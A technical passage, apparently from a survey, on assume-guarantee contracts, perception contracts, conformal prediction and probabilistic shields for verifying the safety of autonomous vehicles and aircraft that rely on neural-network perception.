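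The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of completeness. Maier takes all the properties as given and asks whether the rule allows every correct step from those premises to that conclusion. Namjoshi and Trefler start from a true conclusion and ask whether *some* choice of h₁ and h₂ will prove it, which Maier, discussing their 2000 paper, calls "backward completeness". For rules without auxiliary assertions, backward completeness implies completeness in Maier's sense. By Maier's theorem, then, a circular rule that is sound, compositional and backward-complete must use auxiliary assertions, as Namjoshi and Trefler's rule does.

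In the lamp example, the assertions for components 3 and 8 can be h₁, "if the lamp comes on, it does so after 3 steps", and h₂, "if the lamp comes on, it does so after 8 steps". Together they imply that the lamp never comes on. The assertions give each proof the one fact about the other component that a fixed list of questions would leave out, but each new pair of components needs new assertions.

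Someone has to find the auxiliary assertions, and according to Maier, splitting up the system makes the proof harder to find. A circular proof may fail simply because the right auxiliary assertion is missing, so its failure is not evidence that the system is unsafe. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) automates part of this search by inferring inductive invariants one component at a time.

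### When time has no next step

These inductions move from one step to the next. A car moves continuously, and in continuous time no moment comes directly after another. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, replace the delay with a distinction between two ways of satisfying a contract:

- A component **weakly** satisfies it if, whenever the input has met the assumption up to time t, the output has met the guarantee up to time t.
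- A component **strongly** satisfies it if the output meets the guarantee at the start and always for a little longer than the input meets the assumption, up to t + δ for some δ > 0. The size of δ may vary from moment to moment.

If the connections contain no loops, weak satisfaction by every component is enough. With loops it isn't, as a single equation shows:

x′ = √|w|, x(0) = 0

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes and w is the input. If w stays at 0 up to time t, then x also stays at 0, so the component weakly satisfies the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0". Connecting the output to the input makes w = x. One solution is then x = 0, but x = t²/4 is another, since its rate of change and its square root are both t/2. The connected system can therefore leave 0 even though its only component weakly satisfies its contract.

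The earlier proof fails because this run has no first bad moment. There is no violation at time 0, but at every later time, however early, the violation has already begun. The input and output move away from 0 together, as x and y did when each copied the other in the same instant.

Saoud and colleagues prove that a system with loops meets its combined contract if every component weakly satisfies its own contract, at least one component in each loop does so strongly, and each component's guarantee covers what the next one assumes. The proof supposes that there is a last time T up to which all the guarantees hold. The strong component's guarantee then holds until T + δ, and so do the others around the loop, which contradicts the choice of T.

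The theorem also requires that a guarantee that holds at all times before T must hold at T. "The output stays strictly between −1 and 1" does not meet this requirement. Consider a component that copies its input to its output, with signals that are continuous and start at 0. If the input has stayed strictly inside the limits up to now, it will stay inside for a moment longer, and so will the output. The component therefore strongly satisfies the contract. But when its output is connected to its input, it permits every continuous signal that starts at 0, including one that rises steadily and reaches 1 after a second. The extensions δ get shorter and shorter as the signal approaches 1, so repeating them never extends the guarantee to the moment the signal reaches 1.

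The braking filter's guarantee, a gap above zero, has the same form. Requiring a gap of at least 10 cm would avoid the difficulty. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2025) keeps strict limits and introduces a more demanding "uniform" version of strong satisfaction. This version uses one δ for the whole run, so a finite number of extensions reaches any given time.

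### Getting from weak to strong

Engineers can obtain strong satisfaction by changing the component or by leaving a margin in its contract. In the square-root example, Saoud and colleagues delay the output by a fixed time or update it only at sampling instants. Both changes keep the output at 0 for a while after the input leaves 0, and with feedback the only remaining solution is x = 0.

But sampling changes the component, so the old proof may no longer apply. Maghenem, Ghanbarpour and Saoud (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions*, describe a controller that keeps a point moving around a circle of radius 1. If the controller updates its command continuously, the point never leaves the circle. If it holds each command for a while, the point's squared distance from the centre is 1 + t⁴/4 at time t after the first command, so the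 point leaves the circle however short the interval.

Maghenem and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the equations, a system strongly satisfies the contract without such a change if it would stay safe even with a small extra disturbance at every point.

Making the guarantee narrower than the assumption works in a similar way. Take the component x′ = √w − x, which starts at x = 0. If w stays between 0 and 4, x stays between 0 and 2. When x feeds back into w, we can widen the guarantee to "between 0 and 2.5" and it still meets the assumption. A continuous signal needs some time to get from 2 to 2.5, and this time serves as δ. The component therefore strongly satisfies the widened contract, and the loop is safe. The earlier square-root example left no room to widen the guarantee, because the assumption and the guarantee both allowed only 0.

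For many physical models, weak satisfaction is enough even without spare room. Saoud and colleagues show this for contracts that keep each signal within fixed limits, provided the equations of motion are Lipschitz. This means that a change in the inputs or the state changes the rate of motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The square root violates this condition at 0, where its slope is infinite.

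Safety filters switch between controllers, so their models usually combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) extends the theory to such systems. Strong satisfaction requires the guarantee to still hold after a little more motion or after the next jump, whichever comes. The extra room in the contract must therefore exceed the largest jump the output can make. If the car's acceleration is the signal fed back, and it can drop from +2 to −5 m/s² when the filter intervenes, the contract needs more than 7 m/s² of room. Speed and position do not jump when the filter intervenes, so a contract about them needs much less room.

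### Parts that cannot take a step together

All these rules show that the connected system has no bad runs, but not that it has any runs at all. Namjoshi and Trefler give the example of two components that share a variable x. Whenever x is 0, one component requires it to be 1 at the next step and the other requires it to be 0. Each can run forever alone, but together they have no next step. The system then satisfies every property vacuously, including both "there is no collision" and "there is a collision". Namjoshi and Trefler therefore restrict their rules to compositions in which a joint step always exists.

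In continuous time, a composition can also stop running after a finite time. Saoud and colleagues give the example of a component with input w and output x², where x′ = w and x(0) = 1. It runs forever for many inputs, but feeding its output back as its input gives x′ = x², whose solution, 1/(1 − t), grows without limit as t approaches 1. If an analysis considered only runs that last forever, there would be none to check, so any guarantee would hold trivially. Saoud and colleagues avoid this by including runs that end.

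Two safety filters can block each other even though each has an allowed action in every state it is meant to handle. Suppose the braking car is a bus with standing passengers, and a second filter forbids decelerations above 3 m/s². The bus approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s from 60 m away. The collision filter does not yet require full braking, since braking at 5 m/s² would stop the bus in 40 m. If the bus brakes at 3 m/s², then after 50 m it is still moving at 10 m/s and has 10 m left. The collision filter now requires 5 m/s² to stop the bus in that distance, but the second filter forbids it.

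Each filter has a valid proof, but a model that includes both as constraints has no run beyond this point. The real bus keeps going, and one of the two guarantees fails, depending on how the filters are connected. Solving the safety game for both requirements at once fixes this and gives a smaller set of safe states. At 20 m/s, the bus must then stay more than 400/6 m (about 67 m) from the obstacle instead of 40 m.

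Some models can't block because of how they are built. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the present state, so an input can't affect the output within the same step. Maier notes that two such machines may be connected only if no variable is an output of both. If each also accepts every possible input, a joint next step always exists, and every loop contains a delay. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops an algebra of assume-guarantee proofs for a general class of Moore machines connected in this way.

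### Monitors that share events

Many models describe components by events instead of variables. In the programs that Frenkel and colleagues study, sending and receiving a message are a single event, which happens only when both programs are ready. This convention works well for messages, but it can cause problems when one component is a monitor.

Suppose the model contains the event "pedestrian steps out", which the monitor should record. If the modeller forgets to give the monitor a transition for this event in one of its states, the event can't happen in that state, because shared events require a transition in the monitor. The model then contains no collision with that pedestrian, and the proof succeeds. A real monitor can't stop a pedestrian from stepping out, so its model needs a transition for every shared event in every state, leading to an alarm state where necessary.

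The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft has no transitions for the estimates it excludes. A proof about the controller can ignore those estimates, but the network can still produce them on board the aircraft. To serve as a monitor, the assumption needs added transitions that raise an alarm when the network produces an excluded estimate.

Monitors that can hold back events act as filters, and several of them together can halt a system. For example, a driverless shuttle might have a door and a wheelchair ramp. One monitor holds back "door opens" until the ramp is out, so that nobody falls. Another holds back "ramp extends" until the door is open, so that the ramp doesn't hit it. Either monitor alone lets the passengers leave, but with both, each event has to wait for the other, so neither can happen. Both safety properties still hold, because the door never opens and the ramp never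 extends.

Engineers can find such deadlocks by combining the monitors without the rest of the system and looking for reachable states in which the monitors block all useful events. The monitor for the three-strip taxiway has seven states, so two monitors of that size have at most 49 combined states to search.

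## Learned perception: contracts between the true state and the estimate

The braking filter's guarantee is about the true gap, but the filter acts on an estimate, which a neural network usually computes from camera images. The proofs so far have assumed that the estimate equals the true gap. No real camera meets that assumption, and a modest error can cause a crash, as when the sensor reported a 50 m gap as 55 m. The proof needs a weaker assumption, one that a network has some chance of meeting.

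### Which errors are harmless

Astorga and colleagues call this assumption a perception contract, a set of pairs that each match a true state with an estimate acceptable in that state. The set qualifies as a contract only if it preserves the invariant that proves the system safe. Whenever the invariant holds and the software acts on an acceptable estimate, the invariant must still hold afterwards. An estimate can therefore be wrong and still acceptable, as long as the resulting action keeps the invariant true.

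For the original braking filter, we can write down the most permissive contract. Let g and v be the true gap and speed, ĝ and v̂ the estimates, and D(v) the filter's threshold at speed v, so that D(20) = 54.35 m. The invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance. Braking always preserves it, and any other action preserves it if g is larger than D(v). An estimate is therefore acceptable if

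g > D(v) or ĝ ≤ D(v̂)

The contract requires that either the car really has enough room or the estimate makes the filter brake. At 20 m/s with 200 m of clear road, any estimate is acceptable. With 50 m of clear road and a correct speed reading, an estimate of 54 m is acceptable but 55 m is not.

Astorga and colleagues prove that a system is safe if three conditions hold: it has an invariant that guarantees safety when perception is perfect, the stand-in for the environment can match every real step, and the estimate satisfies the contract in every state the system reaches. The proof is again by induction on the steps.

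The contract mentions the true state, which the network has no access to. The weakest assumption about TaxiNet had the same form, but Păsăreanu and colleagues computed it without any data from the network. Astorga and colleagues also want their contracts to include the harmless errors that a particular network makes.

### Correctness and conformance

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates two obligations. Correctness means that the system is safe if every estimate satisfies the contract. Conformance means that the real camera and network satisfy the contract in all relevant states and environmental conditions.

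The methods of the earlier sections can prove correctness, because it involves the filter, the controller and the motion of the car, but no images. A proof of conformance would need a statement of which images the camera can produce when an obstacle is 50 m ahead, and nobody has one. Tools for verifying neural networks don't help, because they relate pixels to estimates but not to the true gap. Mitra and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot formally verify conformance with these tools. Engineers can still test it in a simulator, or on a track with instruments that measure the true positions.

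A looser contract makes conformance easier to prove but correctness harder. If the contract accepts every estimate, conformance is trivial and correctness is false. If it accepts only exact estimates, correctness is easy to prove, but no network conforms to it. Mitra and colleagues therefore recommend considering both obligations from the start when looking for a contract.

Conformance also seems circular, because the network only has to conform in states that the system reaches, and those states depend on the network. Li and colleagues avoid this by starting with a very rough over-approximation of the reachable states. They can then use a contract that holds on this large set to prove a much tighter limit on where the system goes.

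### The braking car with measurement errors

Suppose the perception component never overestimates the gap by more than 3 m or underestimates the speed by more than 1 m/s. The contract is then g ≥ ĝ − 3 and v ≤ v̂ + 1. The original filter is not safe with such errors, so its threshold has to change.

If the measured speed is 20 m/s, the true speed may be 21 m/s. At that speed the car needs

21 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 22²/10 = 59.15 m

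and since the measured gap may be 3 m too large, the filter must require a reading of more than 62.15 m instead of 54.35 m.

The new filter lets a proposal through only if ĝ > D(v̂ + 1) + 3. In that case g ≥ ĝ − 3 > D(v̂ + 1) ≥ D(v), because the threshold grows with speed. The true state would therefore have passed the old test, and the old correctness proof covers everything that follows. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* proves the same distance formula for a robot at any speed, so replacing a speed of 20 with 21 needs no new proof.

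The speed error accounts for 4.8 m of the extra 7.8 m, and the gap error for 3 m. At a measured 30 m/s, the same speed error would add 6.8 m, so a better speed sensor may help a fast car more than a better camera.

The contract limits only overestimates of the gap, because an underestimate makes the filter brake too early, which is safe. A network that always output a gap of zero would satisfy the contract, even though the car would never move.

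### Limits that vary with the state

Perception errors usually depend on the situation. Suppose the network overestimates the gap by up to 5% of its true value, and the car has to deal with obstacles up to 200 m away. A single error bound for all distances would have to be 10 m, although the error is much smaller for nearby obstacles. A contract that varies with the gap lets the filter use the smaller error where it applies. With the same speed error as before, the required readings are:

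| Measured speed | One bound of 10 m | Bound of 5% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 69.15 m | 62.1 m |
| 5 m/s | 18.15 m | 8.6 m |

The difference matters most in slow traffic, where the uniform bound more than doubles the distance the car must keep. Mitra and colleagues say uniform bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary more.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, measured the benefit of location-specific error bounds on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, with errors that depended strongly on where the car was. Geng and colleagues divided the track into regions, derived an error bound for each, and computed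 the range of states the car could reach at each of 90 steps. The widths of these ranges added up to 9.8 with two regions and 4.4 with seven, but using seven regions increased the computation time from 116 hours to 256. The bounds are statistical and are meant to cover 95% of runs.

### Fitting a contract to images

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write a useful contract by hand, since nobody can predict what errors a large network makes in each situation. They synthesize one from images whose true state is known:

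1. Run the network on the images and check, for each pair of true state and estimate, whether the resulting action preserves the invariant.
2. Have a learning algorithm build a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs and rejects the harmful ones.
3. Have an optimization solver search for any other pair that the tree accepts although it breaks the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the harmful examples and go back to step 2. Otherwise the tree is the contract.

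Astorga and colleagues tried this in simulation on an electric vehicle that keeps to its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. Their first invariant for the vehicle was too strict because it required the vehicle to get closer to the ideal position, centred and aligned with the lane, at every step. Near the centre line, even a tiny error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the line, and the vehicle then steers away from the centre. They therefore dropped the requirement when the vehicle was already close to ideal. They had divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions, and dropping the requirement raised the number of regions in which all training images led to harmless actions from 22 to 30.

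With the relaxed invariant, the method found a contract for every region of both systems:

| | Lane-keeping vehicle | Crop-row robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 24,144 | 7,733 |
| Contracts where all images were harmless | 30 of 30 regions | 14 of 14 regions |
| Average time per region | 321 s | 3 s |
| Contracts where some images were harmful | 10 of 10 regions | 11 of 11 regions |
| Average time per region | 872 s | 1,110 s |

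The vehicle's figures are for speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s. At a constant speed, which should be easier, the same version of the method missed four of the 30 harmless regions.

Astorga and colleagues then simulated 800 new drives with the vehicle and 400 with the robot, and checked whether the contracts accepted the harmless estimates and rejected the harmful ones. In the regions without harmful training images, the contracts were right for 99.89% of the vehicle's estimates and 100% of the robot's. In the other regions, they were right for 88.57% and 99.49%.

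These percentages measure the quality of the contracts, and a region can have a good contract even if the network performs badly there. In the regions with harmful training images, the network violates its contract on those images. The correctness proofs also have a small gap. Sometimes the solver returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximation, and Astorga and colleagues then accepted the contract without a complete proof.

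One contract covers a vehicle that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and points slightly back towards it. It limits how much nearer the centre line, or how much further turned towards it, the network can estimate the vehicle to be than it really is. It sets no limit on how much the network can overestimate the distance to the left, because that error only makes the vehicle steer back harder.

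Simpler shapes cannot express such one-sided limits. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues fitted a linear function to the network's estimates in each region and surrounded its value with the largest ball of estimates that kept the system safe. Astorga and colleagues compared their decision trees with a 2022 version of this method. The balls took about 5 seconds per region to compute, and the trees took more than 90. But in the regions with harmful images, the balls contained on average only 51% of the harmless training pairs, while the trees contained all of them.

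Testing a network against its contract can also reveal errors that don't break the invariant during the test. In one simulated scene, the vehicle was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but the network detected only two lanes and placed the vehicle in the left one. The vehicle therefore held its course when it should have steered right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at a higher speed. The estimate therefore violated the contract, which has to hold for every speed in its range.

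### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

If a network conforms only in good conditions, engineers can try to identify those conditions. Li and colleagues did so for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The varying conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

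Their algorithm begins with the full range of conditions:

1. Sample states and lighting conditions, run the perception software, and fit a contract that covers a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute everywhere the aircraft could go if the estimates varied freely within the contract.
3. If the aircraft always stays in the corridor, accept the conditions. If at some moment every computed position is outside, report a counterexample. Otherwise remove lighting conditions with large errors, divide the starting positions into smaller sets, and repeat.

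After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of conditions with an irregular shape. With the sun at about 14° to 23° to the runway and ambient light close to normal, the landing was not provably safe, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angle, the landing was provably safe with about half the normal ambient light because the sun made up for the missing light, so a rule that only required enough ambient light would have got both cases wrong.

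The simulation results matched this map. All 30 test landings under the accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions left it. In a similar study of a drone flying through gates in fog and poor light, all 20 test flights under accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 under other conditions failed.

The safety theorem, however, requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, and only 92.4% of the landing samples did. In the 30 successful landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates violated the contract, or about 14 per landing. The aircraft evidently tolerated these errors, but the proof does not show why. Calculating the probability of a safe landing from such percentages requires the probabilistic models in the next section.

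The shares also depend on where the samples come from. Li and colleagues say their method makes sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. Mitra and colleagues note that most labelled images come from simulators, which may not resemble the place where the system will operate, and that developers keep retraining the networks. Someone has to test conformance again after each retraining. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes making this a separate stage, so that engineers first verify a model of the system and then validate that model where the system will operate.

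### Acting on the worst state that fits the estimate

The braking filter gets its extra margin by assuming the worst. Given a reading of 62 m and 20 m/s, it acts as if the gap were 59 m and the speed 21 m/s. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) extend this idea to errors that are too irregular to describe with a formula. They reverse the contract, so that it maps each estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. A correction step picks the riskiest state in this set and passes it to the controller. They prove that the system is safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

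A second network, trained on a few thousand pairs of true states and estimates, supplied the sets. Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios with different roads, weather and controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the perception networks alone. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

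In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the set, so the theorem's condition did not hold. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, close to the 92.4% in the landing study, where every test under the accepted conditions succeeded. The overall share of conforming estimates is therefore weak evidence of safety unless we also know where the errors occur and how long they last.

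### What proofs about images add

Some properties of a perception network can be proved. One is local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of a given image cannot change the network's output by more than a stated amount. Suppose an image shows an obstacle 70 m away, and the network reports 71 m. If a proof shows that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% cannot raise the estimate by more than 1 m, then the estimates for all these altered images stay within the 3 m limit on overestimates. The proof extends one successful test to an enormous number of images, provided the alterations do not change the true distance.

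A network can be perfectly robust but inaccurate, though, for example if it reports 70 m for every image. The proofs also cover only images very close to the tested ones, and ordinary events can produce images outside that range. A slight camera tilt, for instance, changes many pixels a great deal in a coordinated way. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that limits on pixel changes miss this structure. They model the geometric changes directly and derive bounds on the images that a range of states can produce. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) similarly uses three-dimensional computer models of scenes to compute the darkest and brightest values each pixel can take as the camera moves through a range of positions.

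The condition a robustness proof must establish can also be stricter than safety requires. Hsieh and colleagues note that a network may misclassify a few images close to a tested one, which makes the proof fail. A moving vehicle can often stay safe despite an occasional misclassified frame, because its position changes only slightly before the next one.

A more ambitious approach is to model the camera and the scene completely. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that built artificial road scenes from triangles, so that a mathematical function gave the exact image for every camera position. This function made proofs about perception possible. The largest scenes had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse.

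Researchers train networks to generate more realistic images, as Cai and colleagues did in their emergency-braking study. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled every cell that was still undecided in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. With the same generator, 6,536 of the 10,000 cells are safe and 3,464 contain collisions. They also built a generator for colour images. Its inputs include physical quantities, such as the lighting, so a proof applies to a stated range of conditions. With it they settled over 80% of the cells, though for a simpler perception network than the one in the original colour benchmark.

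These proofs need no perception contract because they analyse the network together with the generator, but they cover only generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and checked their generator on simulated images, and they say that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

### An adversary who controls the image

A correctness proof holds for every estimate within the contract, including one chosen by an attacker. If an attacker can raise the measured gap by at most 3 m and lower the measured speed by at most 1 m/s, the filter with the 62.15 m threshold remains safe.

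Conformance testing gives no such protection. A network that violates its contract in one image out of a million may be good enough for ordinary traffic, but an attacker can look for that image and show it to the camera every time. The contract makes the search easier because it defines exactly which estimates count as failures. Astorga and colleagues suggest that testers use the contract to search for failures too. Mitra and colleagues describe a related method that finds the states in which a wrong estimate could turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one, then searches for misleading images only in those states. This method has exposed failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

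A robustness proof helps against an attacker who can make only small pixel changes to images near the tested ones, but not against one who puts a sticker on the obstacle or shines a light into the lens.

If the attacker controls the whole image, no network can conform to a useful contract. For example, the camera feed could show a recording of an empty road while an obstacle stands 45 m ahead. Even an ideal network would report an empty road, because the image does not show the obstacle. Any estimate could then occur in any true state, so the filter would have to brake at every reading to be safe. To let the car drive, the filter would need a measurement from a sensor that the attacker does not control.

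## Probabilistic stand-ins and how error rates accumulate

In the landing study, 7.6% of the sampled estimates violated the perception contract. A nondeterministic stand-in ignores how often mistakes happen, so it cannot use that figure. A probabilistic stand-in makes each mistake at the rate measured on test data. The analysis then gives the chance of a violation within a stated time, rather than a classical proof that none can happen.

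### From a table of mistakes to a probability

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model for the taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera and the TaxiNet network with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network takes one state for another. To fill it in, they ran the network on 11,108 images with known true positions and sorted the results into five strips of taxiway and three headings. The counts for the heading were:

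| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The stand-in uses the percentages as its probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the stand-in's estimate is correct 67.5% of the time. A second table gives the probabilities for the strips. The stand-in's size depends only on the number of possible estimates, so a larger network would not make it bigger.

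Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, the tables form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The aircraft starts in the middle strip, pointing straight. The most likely way to leave the taxiway in three moves is this:

1. The controller turns right. It does so if the network reports "middle, pointing left" (0.842 × 0.304), or if it reports a strip on the left and a heading of straight or left (0.010 × 0.979). The total is 26.6%. The aircraft is now in the right strip, pointing right.
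2. The controller goes straight on, with a probability of 19.9%, mostly because the network reports "middle, straight". The aircraft reaches the far right strip.
3. The controller goes straight on again, with a probability of 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The product is 0.9%. The probability of leaving on the left within three moves is below 0.01%, because the network recognises left headings much better than right ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes this difference.

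The paper presents its results for longer runs as graphs. Multiplying out the published probabilities gives a chance of leaving the taxiway of about 7% after nine moves and roughly 21% after 29. The aircraft has a further chance of about 25% of exceeding its heading limit of 35° first. These figures describe an experimental network in a coarse model where one command can move the aircraft a whole strip, so they are weak evidence of how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway. They do show how a table of errors on single images can be used to calculate the probability of failure over a whole run.

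Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks values inside the network. If the values match a pattern linked to large errors, the guard rejects the image and the camera takes another. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network was more accurate on those. In the chain, adding the guard cuts the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

### How reliable the rates are

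A rate measured on a finite number of images may differ from the true rate. The 67.5% figure comes from 7,035 images and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66.4% to 68.6%. Only 398 images show the aircraft in the far left strip. The network placed the aircraft in the middle in 38.2% of them, but the true rate could easily be 34% or 43%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool that carries this uncertainty through the whole chain and returns an interval for the chance of an error. It could not get beyond three moves in two hours, whereas a calculation with fixed rates covered 29 moves in less than a tenth of a second. Even for three moves, they had to leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data. The network never classified a left heading as right, for example, but a mistake with a true rate of 0.14% would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 2,101 images. In a smaller case that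 the tool could handle with or without such mistakes, leaving them out made very little difference.

The analysis assumes that the images come from a fixed distribution, so rates measured in clear weather do not apply in fog. It also assumes that the images are independent draws from that distribution. This must hold for the images in operation too, because the chain draws a new estimate at every step regardless of the previous one.

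Successive frames from a moving camera look alike, so the second premise is doubtful. If the test images came in runs of 100 nearly identical frames, the 7,035 images would be equivalent to about 70 independent ones. The margin on 67.5% would then be about 11 percentage points instead of 1.

### Why long runs fail

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over many steps. If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The taxiing aircraft follows this pattern. After the first few moves, about 1% of the remaining aircraft leave the taxiway at each further move, and another 1.2% turn too far.

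A monitor can prevent these errors, but it has to stop the aircraft to do so. In the study that derived the weakest assumption for TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a monitor to a similar chain that aborts the run when the estimates violate the assumption. A model checker confirmed that the aircraft then never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. But the chance of an abort tends to 1 as the run gets longer. It grew much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

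Suppose that from every state the chance of a violation within the next n steps is at least ε. The chance of avoiding a violation for k consecutive stretches of n steps is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows for any ε above 0. A better network lowers ε, so violations tend to take longer to occur. A useful guarantee about a network that makes mistakes therefore needs a time limit, such as one taxi run or one hour of driving.

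### Conformal prediction

A confusion matrix requires a finite list of possible estimates. Conformal prediction also works for continuous estimates, such as a distance in metres. It uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one.

Suppose engineers take 99 readings of the gap on a test track, where they know the true value. They sort the errors by size and find that the 95th smallest is 3 m. The next reading then has an error of at most 3 m with probability at least 95%.

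The proof only requires counting. If we rank the new error together with the 99 old ones, and nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Leaving ties aside, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error exactly when it takes one of the first 95 places, and the chance of that is 95 in 100. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, provided only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution satisfy this condition, and so do some dependent ones.

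Stricter bounds need more data. The largest of 99 errors gives a 99% bound, but a 99.9% bound takes at least 999 errors.

The 95% is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the readings are taken in fog, the bound could hold for 99% of readings in clear weather and only 59% in fog. The 95% also applies to one reading at a time. The braking filter takes 7,200 readings an hour, so about 360 of them can exceed the bound.

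Engineers can get a bound for whole drives by calibrating on whole drives. They make 99 test drives, note the largest error in each, and use the 95th smallest of these. The next drive then has at most a 5% chance of containing any larger error, even if the errors within a drive are closely related. This bound will be looser than the one for single readings, and it requires 99 drives instead of 99 readings.

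### Shields that allow for wrong estimates

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to build a shield. The network returns a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if a shield with perfect perception would allow it in every state of the set. If no action is safe in all of them, as with the two uncertain starting states on the three-strip taxiway, the shield allows nothing and the aircraft is stuck.

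The test used 5,500 camera images and a simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95%, the robot completed more runs with this shield than with one that used a single estimate.

The paper's theorem covers only perfect perception. If the shield allows an action only when some later behaviour keeps the risk at or below λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the system starts safe and never gets stuck. Scarbro and colleagues leave the corresponding guarantees for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that they calibrated on images from robots without the shield, and the shield changes where the robot goes.

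The conformal shield also doesn't use earlier estimates, although these help to narrow down the true state. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses them. It starts from a confusion matrix with a confidence interval around every rate. Each rate describes how often the network gives a certain estimate in one particular state, so the rates still apply if the shield makes some states more common. The shield uses these rates to maintain a range of probabilities for the true state.

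One of their examples has two states. The probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and an estimate arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the most favourable values give 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield treats it as safe with a probability of 0.54. It blocks the action if the designer requires 0.6.

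Let β be the probability the designer requires, and let γ be the lowest probability that an action suited to the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This bound holds at a confidence level chosen in advance, because the measured intervals may miss the true rates.

For a taxiing aircraft with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding failure is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In simulation, 66% of runs avoided failure, but that includes the 26.5% in which the aircraft got stuck. Only 39.5% reached the end. With β = 0.90, the bound was 12%, and 74.5% of runs avoided failure. The bound is correct, but a designer can learn little from it about what to expect.

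A longer run requires a higher β. For a 99% guarantee, β must be 0.9995 over 20 steps and 0.9999986 over an hour at two decisions a second. TaxiNet's estimates are nowhere near reliable enough to support a β that high.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two designs on the same simulated perception data, each at the setting where it failed least. The conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished the remaining 2%. The interval-based shield finished more runs (22%) but also failed more often (32%), and it got stuck in the other 46%.

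### Why a probabilistic shield cannot have both guarantees

A classical shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a controller that is already safe. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that once some risk is acceptable, no shield can provide both guarantees in general, even when given the true state and all the probabilities.

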